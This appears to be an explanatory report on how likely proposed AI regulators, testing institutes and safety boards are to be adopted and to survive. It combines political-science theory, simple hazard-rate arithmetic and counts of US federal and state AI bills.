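# How likely new AI regulators and safety boards are to be adopted and to last

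## What it means to adopt an oversight body and keep it

An AI oversight body is an organisation whose task is to check how companies or public agencies build and use artificial intelligence, and sometimes to stop them. Governments set up such bodies by law, executive order or ministerial decision, and companies set them up through a charter or an internal policy. Proposals for new ones are common, but an announced body may never be created or may not last. Whether a body is created and whether it still does its job ten years later are separate questions, and the evidence on them comes from different sources.

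### Kinds of body

A regulator can give orders, forbid things and impose fines. One example is the team that the European Union unveiled on 31 July 2026 to police AI companies around the world, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

A testing institute examines AI models and reports its findings, but other bodies impose any penalties. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the country's industry department. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a plan for the institute to assess models and a separate new regulator to impose penalties. The American counterpart to the institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

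An advisory or investigating board has influence only through what it recommends or uncovers. Lupa.cz's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* reported that the Czech government created an advisory council under the prime minister in November 2026, with unpaid members from universities and companies. A presidential task force is a group of serving officials that a president assembles for a particular job. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the current American example, the Super Intelligence Force, as a coordinating group with a report due within 120 days. An internal safety body is a committee, board, trust or team that oversees the safety of its own company's AI, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

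Oversight bodies differ in who can end them. A statutory body is created by law, and abolishing it normally takes another law. A president, minister or department can create a body without a new law, and a successor can usually close it the same way. Inside a company, the board or the chief executive decides, unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

### From proposal to working body

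A bill, a recommendation or an announced plan is a proposal. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian regulator in November 2026, and that it would require companies to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. The regulator was still a proposal at that point because Australia had yet to legislate for it.

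Adoption is the formal creation of a body by statute, executive order, regulation, corporate charter or company policy. A pledge does not count as adoption. For example, six American technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that calls for outside reviews and internal checks, but signing was voluntary and the text seems to carry no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out. One of the six would be adopting an oversight body if it wrote a review board into its charter.

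A body starts to operate when it has the people, money and authority to do its first piece of work, which can be well after it is adopted. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports that Ireland's government appointed the chairwoman and board of its AI Office in August 2026. Until then, the office had no one to lead it. New York's attorney general created a unit on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The unit therefore cannot enforce its main law for its first six weeks.

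A regulator can have staff for a role before the law gives it that role. Lupa.cz reported that the Czech telecommunications office has had a department for AI supervision since September, although the bill that would make the office the country's main AI supervisor had not yet reached the lower house of parliament.

A body that has started operating may still lack the resources it needs. In October 2026, two months after the EU presented its enforcement team, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Survival, the last stage, therefore means that the body still exists and can still do the work its founders created it to do.

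### What can happen to a body

In 1994 Republicans in the US Congress promised to close three science agencies of the Interior Department. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes a different outcome for each. Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, along with its jobs and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and tasks moved to the US Geological Survey. The Survey, the third agency, carried on as it had since 1879.

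Two other outcomes are harder to see from outside. One is redirection, in which the body keeps its staff or its place but gets a different purpose, often with a new name. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a review of twelve studies, mentions the Australian Wheat Board, which began as a respected institution rooted in farmers' shared values and became an international grain trader, AWB Ltd, before a scandal ended it. No single date marks the end of the old Wheat Board.

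Hollowing-out leaves an oversight body on paper but without the staff, money, members or powers to do its work. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, describe how American presidents have done this on purpose. A president can leave posts empty and agencies without permanent heads, move resources elsewhere, sideline experts, load staff with busywork or damage the agency's reputation. Freeman and Jacobs contrast this with repealing a particular rule, which normally follows a public procedure, can be reviewed by a court, and can be reversed fairly easily by the next administration. When an agency has lost its experienced people, a successor must first spend time rebuilding it. They find examples as far back as Richard Nixon, who withheld agencies' funds, and conclude that existing law does little to prevent the practice. A body can also waste away because nobody cares enough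 to fund it, with much the same result for the people it was meant to protect.

Many cases fall between keeping an agency intact and abolishing it, and a list of abolished agencies would miss them. Britain created its Food Standards Agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares. After the 2010 election, press reports suggested that the new government might abolish it. The agency survived and kept responsibility for food safety, but it lost food labelling and authenticity to government departments (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*). When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

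### How to count an ending

Counting only outright abolition therefore overstates how durable public bodies are, because it treats bodies that were hollowed out or redirected, and often those absorbed into other bodies, as survivors. Counting every renaming as an ending understates their durability. In 1998 the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency to signal a more international outlook, and the agency went on controlling air traffic. Kuipers and colleagues note that some researchers would still record this as the end of one agency and the start of another.

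Greasley and Hanretty make a serious argument for treating a merged or renamed agency as a new one. They hold that a reputation for independence belongs to a particular, named agency with a track record, so after a merger or a change of name outsiders no longer know what to expect. Their best example is the Independent Television Commission, which Parliament replaced in 2003 with Ofcom, a communications regulator that also took over the regulatory functions of four other agencies. The five came from different traditions, and a broadcaster could not assume that Ofcom would decide as the old commission had. The argument is persuasive for mergers of that size, but much weaker where the name changes and the staff, powers and habits stay. It also concerns what companies can rely on, and someone who wants to know whether oversight continues will care more about whether the same work is still being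 done.

Lewis takes a middle course. He counts an agency as ended if Congress or the president eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. He does not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency into a larger one.

These choices affect the results. Kuipers and colleagues ranked studies by how readily each one records an ending, and the yearly rate of endings ranged from 0.4 per cent in the strictest study to 3.1 per cent in the loosest. The studies also cover different countries and periods, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. Kuipers and colleagues advise recording each kind of transition separately and letting the reader add them up. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, did this for 483 Dutch agencies founded between 1945 and 2012 and found that the different transitions had different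 causes. A design that protects a body from abolition may therefore not protect it from a merger.

### The arithmetic

The hazard rate is the chance that a body that exists at the start of a year will end during that year. The survival probability is the chance that a body still exists a given number of years after its creation.

Dividing the number of endings by the total number of years that all the bodies were at risk gives an estimate of the average hazard. Lewis has 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8 per cent a year. For the yearly rates in their comparison, Kuipers and colleagues instead divided the share of agencies that ended by the length of the period studied, as if every agency had existed throughout. This gave 1.2 per cent for the same data. At a constant 1.2 per cent a year, about 89 per cent of agencies would last ten years, compared with about 68 per cent at 3.8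 per cent.

If the hazard is the same every year, call it h, then a share 1 − h of bodies gets through the first year, the same share of those gets through the second, and so on. After t years the survival probability is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly hazard | Alive after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
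| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

For a body that is still only a proposal, there is one more step:

chance that it exists in year t = chance of adoption × chance of survival to year t, given adoption.

If a proposed oversight body has a 30 per cent chance of being adopted and, once adopted, a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving ten years after adoption is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The chance that it is both adopted and survives that long is 0.30 × 0.60, or about 18 per cent. These inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates for any real proposal. The calculation also assumes that adoption, if it happens, happens immediately. If the 30 per cent is spread evenly over the next three years, the chance that the body exists at the end of year ten rises to about 20 per cent, because a later start leaves less time to fail.

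Whether the chance of adoption or the annual hazard matters more depends on the time horizon. Doubling the chance of adoption to 60 per cent doubles the chance that the body is adopted and still in place at any horizon, which at ten years means a rise from 18 to 36 per cent. Halving the hazard to 2.5 per cent raises that chance only from 18 to 23 per cent at ten years, but from 6 to 14 per cent at thirty. People who want a body in place for the next few years should therefore worry mostly about getting it adopted, but if they want it to last a generation, they should worry at least as much about how it might end.

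The estimated yearly risk of failure has to cover every way a body can fail, including continuing to exist without being able to do its work. If a body has a 2 per cent risk of abolition each year and a further 3 per cent risk of losing the ability to do its work, counting only abolitions would put its chance of surviving ten years at 82 per cent, but the chance that it can still do its work after ten years is 60 per cent.

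Real hazards change with politics and with a body's age, though researchers disagree about whether the first years are the safest or the most dangerous. Lewis estimates that an agency's hazard rises by about 67 per cent when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. If the illustrative body spends four years under its founders' party and six under the other, its chance of surviving each year is 0.95 under the first and about 0.92 under the second. Multiplying the ten yearly chances gives a ten-year survival of about 48 per cent, down from 60 per cent with a constant hazard.

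Adoption and survival are also linked, which is why the second factor reads "given adoption". Sponsors often win the last votes for a reform by giving up powers, funding or protections that may have helped the body last. For example, a strong version of a bill might have a 20 per cent chance of passing and a 3 per cent yearly hazard, and a diluted one a 40 per cent chance and an 8 per cent hazard. After ten years the diluted body is more likely to exist, at 17 per cent against 15. After twenty years the strong one is, at 11 per cent against 8. Adoption and survival can also rise together. Lewis observes that the coalition behind a new agency keeps protecting it, while opponents who failed to prevent its creation try to destroy it when they get the chance. A body that passed with broad support may therefore be safer than average, and one that passed narrowly may face opponents ready to abolish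 it.

### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on these two probabilities, and none is good enough alone. Political theory explains why legislators create bodies and why some last, but it gives no numbers, and a theorist can fit it to most outcomes after the fact. Counts of how many proposals become law do give numbers, though these depend heavily on which proposals the counter treats as serious. Statistical studies of agency lifetimes are the best source on hazards, but they mostly cover older agencies in a few countries, and Lewis leaves out advisory commissions and research institutions, which many AI bodies closely resemble. Histories of earlier technology bodies supply the detail that statistics lack, but their sample is biased because people remember the bodies that lasted or ended spectacularly. The record of AI bodies in governments and companies is the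 most directly relevant evidence and the most limited, because the bodies are few and young. Polls measure what people favour, which can differ greatly from what legislatures pass, and forecasts are only as good as the forecasters' understanding of all the other evidence.

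## Theories of why oversight bodies are created and why they last

Political scientists have separate theories about why governments create public bodies and why some of those bodies last. Most of these theories come from the study of American government. They are easy to fit to events afterwards, so it matters what evidence would count against each one and what a rival theory would predict instead.

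### Getting a body created

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that a new law becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready and the political moment is favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy and concluded that these three conditions develop more or less independently. Specialists often work out proposals years before anyone in power wants them, and elections, new appointments and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to take up. Kingdon called the period when all three conditions are met a policy window, and thought that windows usually close quickly.

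A policy window, a short period when a new body can win approval, can open after an election or a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. That period is too short to design a body from scratch. If Kingdon is right, the regulator that a government creates after an AI accident will be one that somebody had already drafted, perhaps for a different danger.

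Nearly every law follows a problem, a proposal and a political opening, so it is easy to find a window afterwards. A fair test would also count the accidents that came with a ready bill and willing leaders but led to no law. If there are many, something other than timing decides whether a law passes, and the obvious candidate is resistance from those who would have to pay.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on nearly everyone. Public opinion matters most when both are widely spread, as with state pensions. When both are concentrated, as in disputes between employers and unions, the two sides fight over the policy. In what Wilson called client politics, a policy such as a subsidy for one industry benefits a few people a lot and costs everyone else very little, so it tends to pass quietly. Car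 safety and clean air laws benefit everyone a little and cost a few companies a lot. The companies organise and the public mostly doesn't, so these laws need an entrepreneur, Wilson's term for someone who can mobilise public feeling, often with the help of a scandal.

A regulator for frontier developers would resemble a car safety regulator, in that a handful of companies would bear most of the cost and the public would share the benefit. Wilson's account therefore suggests that such a regulator is hard to create and that its early years will be difficult, because the companies will still attend every hearing after the public has lost interest.

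Companies often do not oppose new regulators, though the preceding argument assumes they do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. If he is right, what looks like public-spirited reform may be client politics. Companies have at least three reasons to ask for a regulator.

One reason a company may accept a federal AI regulator is to get preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. Without it, a company that sells the same model in fifty American states may face many different sets of requirements. But preemption alone would give the company a single national rule, so this motive gives it no particular reason to care whether the regulator is any good.

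Regulation can also keep rivals out. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes how this worked in American aviation. An airline that wanted to fly a new route had to prove to the Civil Aeronautics Board that service would be inadequate without it, which was close to impossible if another airline already flew the route. Fixed compliance costs can have a similar but milder effect. A $5 million audit costs 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 10 per cent for one with $50 million.

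The remaining reason companies ask for oversight is to gain public trust. Customers cannot easily check whether a model is safe, and they have cause to doubt the seller's assurances. An outside body can help only if it can embarrass the company that asked for it. A general statement that an industry wants regulation is therefore weak evidence that its companies would accept such a body. Their support for a particular bill that sets out the body's powers and budget is better evidence.

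A bill then needs votes, and Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) starts from the fact that a bare majority is usually not enough in the United States. Sixty of the hundred senators normally have to agree to end debate, and if the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber have to override the veto. If the senators stood in a line from the most supportive of a new regulator to the most hostile, the sixtieth would usually decide whether the bill passed. If the president opposed the bill, the deciding votes would be those of the sixty-seventh senator and the House member at the same two-thirds point.

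Suppose we rate possible regulators from 0, for no regulator, to 10, for one that can halt the training of a model. The fifty-first senator would vote for anything up to 7, the sixtieth for anything up to 4 and the sixty-seventh for anything up to 2. If the House has similar views, supporters can get up to a 4 under a friendly president but only up to a 2 under a president who wants no regulator, even though a majority of senators would vote for a 7.

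The hurdles to creating a statutory body also protect it once it exists, because a bill to abolish it has to clear them too. According to McNollgast, an agency is safe from being overruled if it sufficiently satisfies just one player who can block legislation. Annual funding, by contrast, runs out if Congress does nothing. A president can use the veto to hold spending down, but not to get more than Congress wants to give. Deadlock can therefore save a regulator from abolition and still leave it with too little money to do its work.

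Krehbiel's account leaves out party leaders. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that majority-party leaders keep a bill off the floor when most of their party's members oppose it. If they are right, a bill can fail even when sixty senators would vote for it, and forecasts based on likely votes would overstate the chance of adoption.

A president who creates a body by executive order doesn't need sixty Senate votes. But McNollgast point out that Congress can use a funding bill to forbid any spending on the order, and that threatening a veto is usually a poor way to get the money restored.

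### Why bodies are built the way they are

The people who get a regulator through a legislature know that they will not be in office forever. Terry Moe argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that this worry shapes the regulator's design. Its supporters try to protect it from their successors by keeping the number of political appointees low, putting the agency somewhere safe in the structure of government and making its decisions resemble those of a court. Fixed terms and rules on party balance serve the same purpose. Design features that limit political control in this way are called insulation. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways because "Transportation should be no political football" (quoted in Lewis, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, 2004).

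Opponents also shape the design, because supporters usually need some of their votes. "Opponents want structures that work against effective performance," Moe wrote, and they also want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency. The resulting body is a compromise that nobody would have chosen on technical grounds. Some historians similarly see early American regulatory agencies as a compromise between liberal reformers and agrarian populists, according to *From classical to progressive liberalism*.

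An AI regulator with wide duties, few inspectors and a long appeals process would fit Moe's description well. But Gersen (2011), surveying this literature in *Designing Agencies*, notes the more innocent argument that slow procedures exist to make decisions fair, open and legitimate. If Moe is right, regulators created despite strong opposition should have more of these handicaps than those created with little opposition, whereas the strength of the opposition should make little difference if the procedures are there for fairness.

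McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, start with the bargain among the people who create an agency. The House, the Senate and the president might all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each knows that the others will later have chances to pull the agency towards their own preferences. Promises to hold back are not believable, so the deal may fail. They argue that detailed statutes and procedures can make these promises credible by making later interference difficult.

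Procedures can also preserve the influence of the coalition that created an agency. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McNollgast argue that such a coalition gives its supporters rights to take part in decisions, so that the agency can run on "autopilot" after the coalition has broken up. The burden of proof may be the strongest tool of this kind. An American drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McNollgast report that the agency had regulated none of 50,000 chemicals in commerce under these provisions. An AI law could put the burden of proof on the developer before release or on the regulator afterwards, and this choice might well matter more than the size of the fines.

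Budgets can bias an agency in the same way. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to contract out the writing of its rules, usually for less than the work cost. According to McNollgast, the work went to organisations willing to cover the difference, namely testing organisations backed by manufacturers or consumer groups. In 1981 Congress required the commission to give trade associations a chance to write voluntary standards.

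It is less clear whether these arrangements reliably do what their designers want. Gersen describes a study of the agency that ran Medicare, the American health programme for older people, as it introduced a new way of paying doctors. During public consultation, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is one case, but it suggests that the right to take part in a decision helps those with the strongest motive to use it, regardless of whom Congress meant to help.

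### When insulation is worth its price

Founders who insulate a body from their successors also give up some control over it themselves. Suppose a coalition is setting up an AI regulator. A flexible regulator, whose head the government can dismiss at will, is worth 100 to the coalition while the coalition holds power and 20 once its opponents take over and appoint their own people. An insulated regulator is worth 70 in either case.

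If p is the chance of losing power, the flexible body is worth

100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p.

The insulated body is worth more when 70 > 100 − 80p, which is when p, the government's chance of losing office, is above 37.5 per cent. A government that expects to lose should therefore insulate its regulator, while one that is confident of staying in office should keep it flexible. Gersen cites some evidence for this from research by Craig Volden, which found that American state legislators used insulated boards more when they faced more political uncertainty.

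Concessions to opponents raise the threshold for insulating the body. If they reduce the insulated body's value from 70 to 55, the coalition should insulate it only when the coalition's chance of losing is above 45/80, or about 56 per cent.

Lewis identifies a more basic problem. Founders insulate a body because they fear a new majority, but a new majority that can pass laws can remove the insulation as well. Let q be the chance that the opponents do this once they are in power, which leaves the founders with 20 again. The insulated body is now worth 70 − 50pq, and the coalition should choose it only when

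p > 30 / (80 − 50q).

| Chance that a new majority removes the insulation | Chance of losing power above which insulation pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 100% | never |

If removal is certain, a party that chooses insulation loses 30 points while in office and gains nothing in return. This is roughly the situation in a two-party parliamentary system, where the party that wins an election can usually pass what it likes. Lewis cites an argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell that politicians there instead protect policies by delivering the benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the recipients, so that ending the policy becomes politically painful.

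In the United States q is lower, because the new majority also needs sixty votes in the Senate and a president who will sign. Even so, the Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, though both were independent commissions. Courts can also remove an agency's insulation without a vote in Congress. *Agency Design and Political Control* notes that the Supreme Court has continued to wrestle with whether various agency structures are constitutional.

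Lewis suggests that insulated agencies might last partly because Congress approves of what they do, as well as because it is hard to pass a law closing them. Presidents change quickly and can differ greatly from one another, while the views of the middle member of Congress change slowly. An agency that the president cannot easily direct will therefore tend to stay close to what Congress wants, so Congress will have less reason to close it.

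His proposed test compares agencies that have fixed terms and party balance with otherwise similar agencies. Creating an agency by statute makes it harder to abolish, but these two features hardly do. If agencies with them last longer, the reason is more likely to be approval than the difficulty of abolishing them. Lewis found that insulated agencies as a group lasted significantly longer, but he assumed that their policies were closer to what Congress wanted, because no measure exists to check this.

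The two explanations lead to different expectations if Congress changes sharply. If the difficulty of legislating protects an agency, it should survive as long as its opponents lack the votes to change the law. If approval protects it, a hostile Congress will look for another way to hurt it, most obviously through its budget. Neither explanation covers the possibility that two parties that expect to alternate in power for decades may leave each other's agencies alone, because each has something to lose from retaliation. This restraint could keep a weakly insulated body alive for a long time, even though it doesn't appear in the statute.

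### Why some bodies become hard to remove

A regulator that companies could ignore in its first year may be hard to replace by its tenth, because by then companies have compliance departments that know its forms, auditors sell work based on its standards, and other laws borrow its definitions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, calls this path dependence. Each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes more expensive.

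He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. At the start, the chance of drawing red is 50 per cent. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the chance of another red is 80 per cent. When the urn holds a thousand balls, one more hardly changes the mix. Early draws therefore matter much more than later ones, and nobody can predict where the proportions will settle.

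Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence, partly because formal institutions are hard to change and partly because people with authority can use that authority to increase their advantage. His argument implies that the longer an oversight body has lasted, the less likely it should be to end in any given year. The arrangement that becomes fixed may still be worse than one that lost out early.

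Pierson's urn illustration includes no opponents trying to take balls out, but a regulator's first large fine may unite companies that had never worked together against it. Pierson also mentions a looser meaning of path dependence, in which an early step matters because it provokes a reaction in another direction. If that pattern is more common for regulators, the danger to a regulator's survival should peak after its first serious enforcement action rather than in its first year.

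Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed several American reforms after they passed and found that they lasted when they broke up old alliances and led people to invest on the assumption that the new rules would stay. The book's clearest example of success is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress removed existing airlines' protection. New carriers entered, the older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and soon there was no united industry left to ask for the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. It closed loopholes in return for lower tax rates, but no group had much of a stake in keeping the loopholes closed, and later Congresses restored many special provisions.

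The airline case should make supporters of regulators somewhat cautious, because the reform that lasted led to an agency's closure. But the same mechanism can help a regulator last. An AI regulator would gain a constituency, meaning organised groups that benefit from it and will defend it, if insurers used its audits to set premiums or if companies had spent heavily on meeting its standards and did not want cheaper rivals to skip them. A testing institute that publishes voluntary reports changes fewer investments, so fewer people would lose money if it closed.

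Patashnik's argument has a gap, because companies may invest in a standard without caring who enforces it, and might be content for a weaker agency to take it over. His account would then predict that the rules survive, but not necessarily the body that enforces them. Partisanship also matters. Lewis found a higher hazard of termination under presidents of another party, which suggests that political turnover can matter a lot regardless of the interests that have grown up around an agency.

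Political turnover need not do its work all at once. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), describe four ways in which an institution can change gradually:

- Displacement replaces the old rules with new ones. For example, a government might abolish an AI regulator and give its tasks to a ministry under a different law.
- Layering adds new rules beside the old ones. The regulator keeps its powers, but a new law exempts open models or sets up a second body with overlapping duties.
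- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world changes around them. A law that covers models above a fixed amount of training computation will miss dangerous ones if developers learn to build them with less.
- Conversion keeps the rules and uses them for another purpose. This is close to redirection, as when a safety institute's new leaders turn it towards helping domestic companies sell abroad.

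Mahoney and Thelen argue that the route opponents take depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. Strong defenders and loose rules lead to drift, because opponents cannot repeal the law but can decline to update or enforce it. Strong defenders and tight rules lead to layering. When defenders are weak, tight rules lead to displacement and loose rules lead to conversion.

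This helps to explain why a design that prevents abolition may do nothing to prevent decline. A statutory AI regulator with firm support in the legislature should be hard to displace, but its law can go out of date within a few years, and the votes that protect the law from repeal can also stop its supporters from updating it. An institute that rests on a minister's decision and has a vague mandate is more open to conversion. A theory of sudden change would instead predict long quiet periods followed by closure after an election or a scandal. Closure dates alone cannot show which theory is right, because a body may have been losing staff and influence for years before a new government shut it.

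### Three kinds of AI body compared

These theories are about governments and fit companies only loosely, since an internal safety body needs no votes in a legislature. The idea of a credible promise applies best. A company may want to convince customers, employees or a government that it will hold back a dangerous model, and a committee with real powers can help. But if the directors who created the committee can also remove its powers, q is close to 1 and the promise is weak. The promise is stronger when someone outside the company must consent to any change.

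| Theory | Statutory regulator | Executive-created institute | Internal company committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | Follows a shock or an election and uses a bill that already existed | Appears sooner, because one leader can act | Follows a scandal or pressure from staff |
| Who pays and who gains | Hard to create if developers oppose it, and under pressure from them later | Easier to create, because it costs companies little | Appears when it is cheaper than outside rules |
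| Pivotal votes | Hard to create or abolish, but weak on funding | Easy to create and easy to close | No outside votes needed to create or close it |
| Compromise and insulation | Starts with handicaps that opponents demanded | Fewer handicaps and less protection | Protected only if founders distrust their successors |
| Credible promise | Procedures keep favouring the founding coalition | Weak, because a successor can undo it | Weak unless outsiders must agree to changes |
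| Path dependence | Risk of closure falls with age | Risk falls if others come to rely on its tests | Risk falls if product releases come to depend on it |
| Reorganised interests | Lasts if companies, auditors and insurers invest around it | Lasts if companies need its results | Lasts if customers or insurers insist on it |
| Gradual change | Drift or layering | Conversion | Conversion or displacement |

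## How often proposals for new bodies are adopted

Members of the 118th US Congress, whose two-year term began in January 2023, introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, both of which can become law. Of these, 274 (1.7 per cent) became law. The total is the sum of the official counts for the first year, 10,617 (Congressional Record, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2024), and the second, 5,937 (Congressional Record, *Final Resume of Congressional Activity*, 2026).

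Congress used to pass a larger share of its bills. POPVOX (2011) reported that it had passed about 5 per cent since 1999. The figures in LegiScan's database, *US Congress Legislature*, work out at about 2 per cent for each of the two Congresses between 2019 and 2022. LegiScan's totals appear to include resolutions that can never become law, so the true shares were slightly higher.

Enactment rates measured before a Congress ends are misleadingly low. By late March 2024 the 118th Congress had enacted 42 of 11,877 bills, or 0.4 per cent, according to PolitiFact's *Is the current Congress the least productive* (2024). It enacted another 232 in its last nine months. The 119th Congress had enacted 101 laws by June 2026, about 0.6 per cent of the measures in LegiScan's count. According to Legis1 (2026), earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals between that point and the end of the term.

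### AI bills

Counts of federal AI bills are rougher, because each group counting them uses its own definition of an AI bill. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, listed more than 150 in the 118th Congress, and none of them seems to have become law as a separate act. For the 119th, the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a tally of 22 bills by mid-June 2025, one of which, on intimate images, had become law. Members have introduced many more since, so one in 22 is not a reliable rate for forecasting.

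State legislatures pass a much larger share. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 AI bills and 99 laws in 2024, or 16 per cent, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, or 12 per cent. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It counts 210 in 2025, of which 20 had passed, or just under 10 per cent. PYMNTS (2025) gives roughly 1,000 bills and 100 laws for the same year. The three counts of laws for 2025 differ by up to a factor of seven, but the share of bills passed is roughly 10 to 12 per cent in each.

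The 2026 figures are incomplete, and no single source gives both the number of bills and the number enacted. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported over 800 bills by 20 March, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) later put the number above 1,500. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reported that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of that year. The 109 laws are about 7 per cent of the bills in Engine's count. If the rest of 2026 follows the pattern of 2025, the year will end with about 143 laws, or between 9 and 10 per cent.

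Party control explains less of the difference between states in enacting AI laws than one might expect. Brennen found that 61 per cent of the states where Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law by July 2026, against 69 per cent of the states where Democrats do. Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that Republican-leaning states enacted more AI laws than Democratic-leaning ones in 2025, although Republican-leaning states accounted for only 42 per cent of the bills.

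### Creating a body or adding a duty

None of these rates measures how often proposals for new oversight bodies are adopted. Most AI laws require somebody to do something, such as warn users that a chatbot is not human, and leave enforcement to an existing office. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) describes three Texas laws from that year. One created an AI Division, whose job is to help state agencies use the technology rather than to provide oversight. The other two created no new body and required staff training and an inventory of the state's AI systems.

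Bills in Congress that look alike in a tracker also differ in whether they would create a new body. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists a bill for a task force on AI in financial services close to one that orders a study and one that sets up a pilot programme. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers several plans for frontier developers that would give new powers or tasks to existing parts of government, including the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Only two of the plans it covers for these developers clearly call for a new safety agency, and one of those is a framework from a senator-elect rather than a bill.

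Judging by their titles, only one of the first 25 laws of the 118th Congress listed in the Congressional Record created a body, a task force on the safety notices that pilots receive. Two others named veterans' clinics, and another ordered commemorative coins. Longer laws can create bodies that their titles do not mention, and 25 is a small sample. Still, anyone who applies the 1.7 per cent rate to a new regulator is using a figure based largely on laws about clinics, coins and routine extensions, most of which nobody opposed.

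### Bodies that presidents create alone

New bodies can also be created without a bill. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (William Howell and David Lewis, 2002) examined the 425 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Executive action created about 58 per cent of them, or nearly 250, through presidential orders, orders by department heads or reorganisation plans. Congress created the rest by statute.

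Howell and Lewis found that agencies created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president. These agencies were more likely to be under the president's direct control and less likely to have features such as a board or fixed terms. Presidents also created more agencies when Congress found it harder to legislate. Deadlock in Congress therefore lowers the chance of a statutory AI regulator and raises the chance of an institute or task force that answers to the president.

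Lewis appears to give two different shares for agencies created by executive action in his 2004 article. He classes 42 per cent of the 423 agencies in his data, created between 1946 and 1997, as statutory, which leaves 58 per cent for executive action. But a footnote puts the executive share at "over 40 per cent", which is literally compatible with 58 but an odd way to describe a clear majority. Lewis may have used a narrower definition in the footnote, or swapped the two shares by mistake. The 58 per cent figure is preferable because it follows from how he coded the agencies and matches the earlier study by Howell and Lewis.

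Lewis's figures need some adjustment before being applied to AI. Until the mid-1980s, presidents could usually submit a reorganisation plan that took effect unless Congress stopped it. Lewis explains that this authority lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, so presidents now have one fewer way to create new bodies. But his data leave out advisory commissions, which presidents often create. Including them would probably raise the share of bodies created by executive action.

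The 58 per cent is also a share of only the agencies that were created. No one keeps a list of the orders that presidents considered and dropped, so there is no equivalent of the 1.7 per cent for executive action.

### What disasters change

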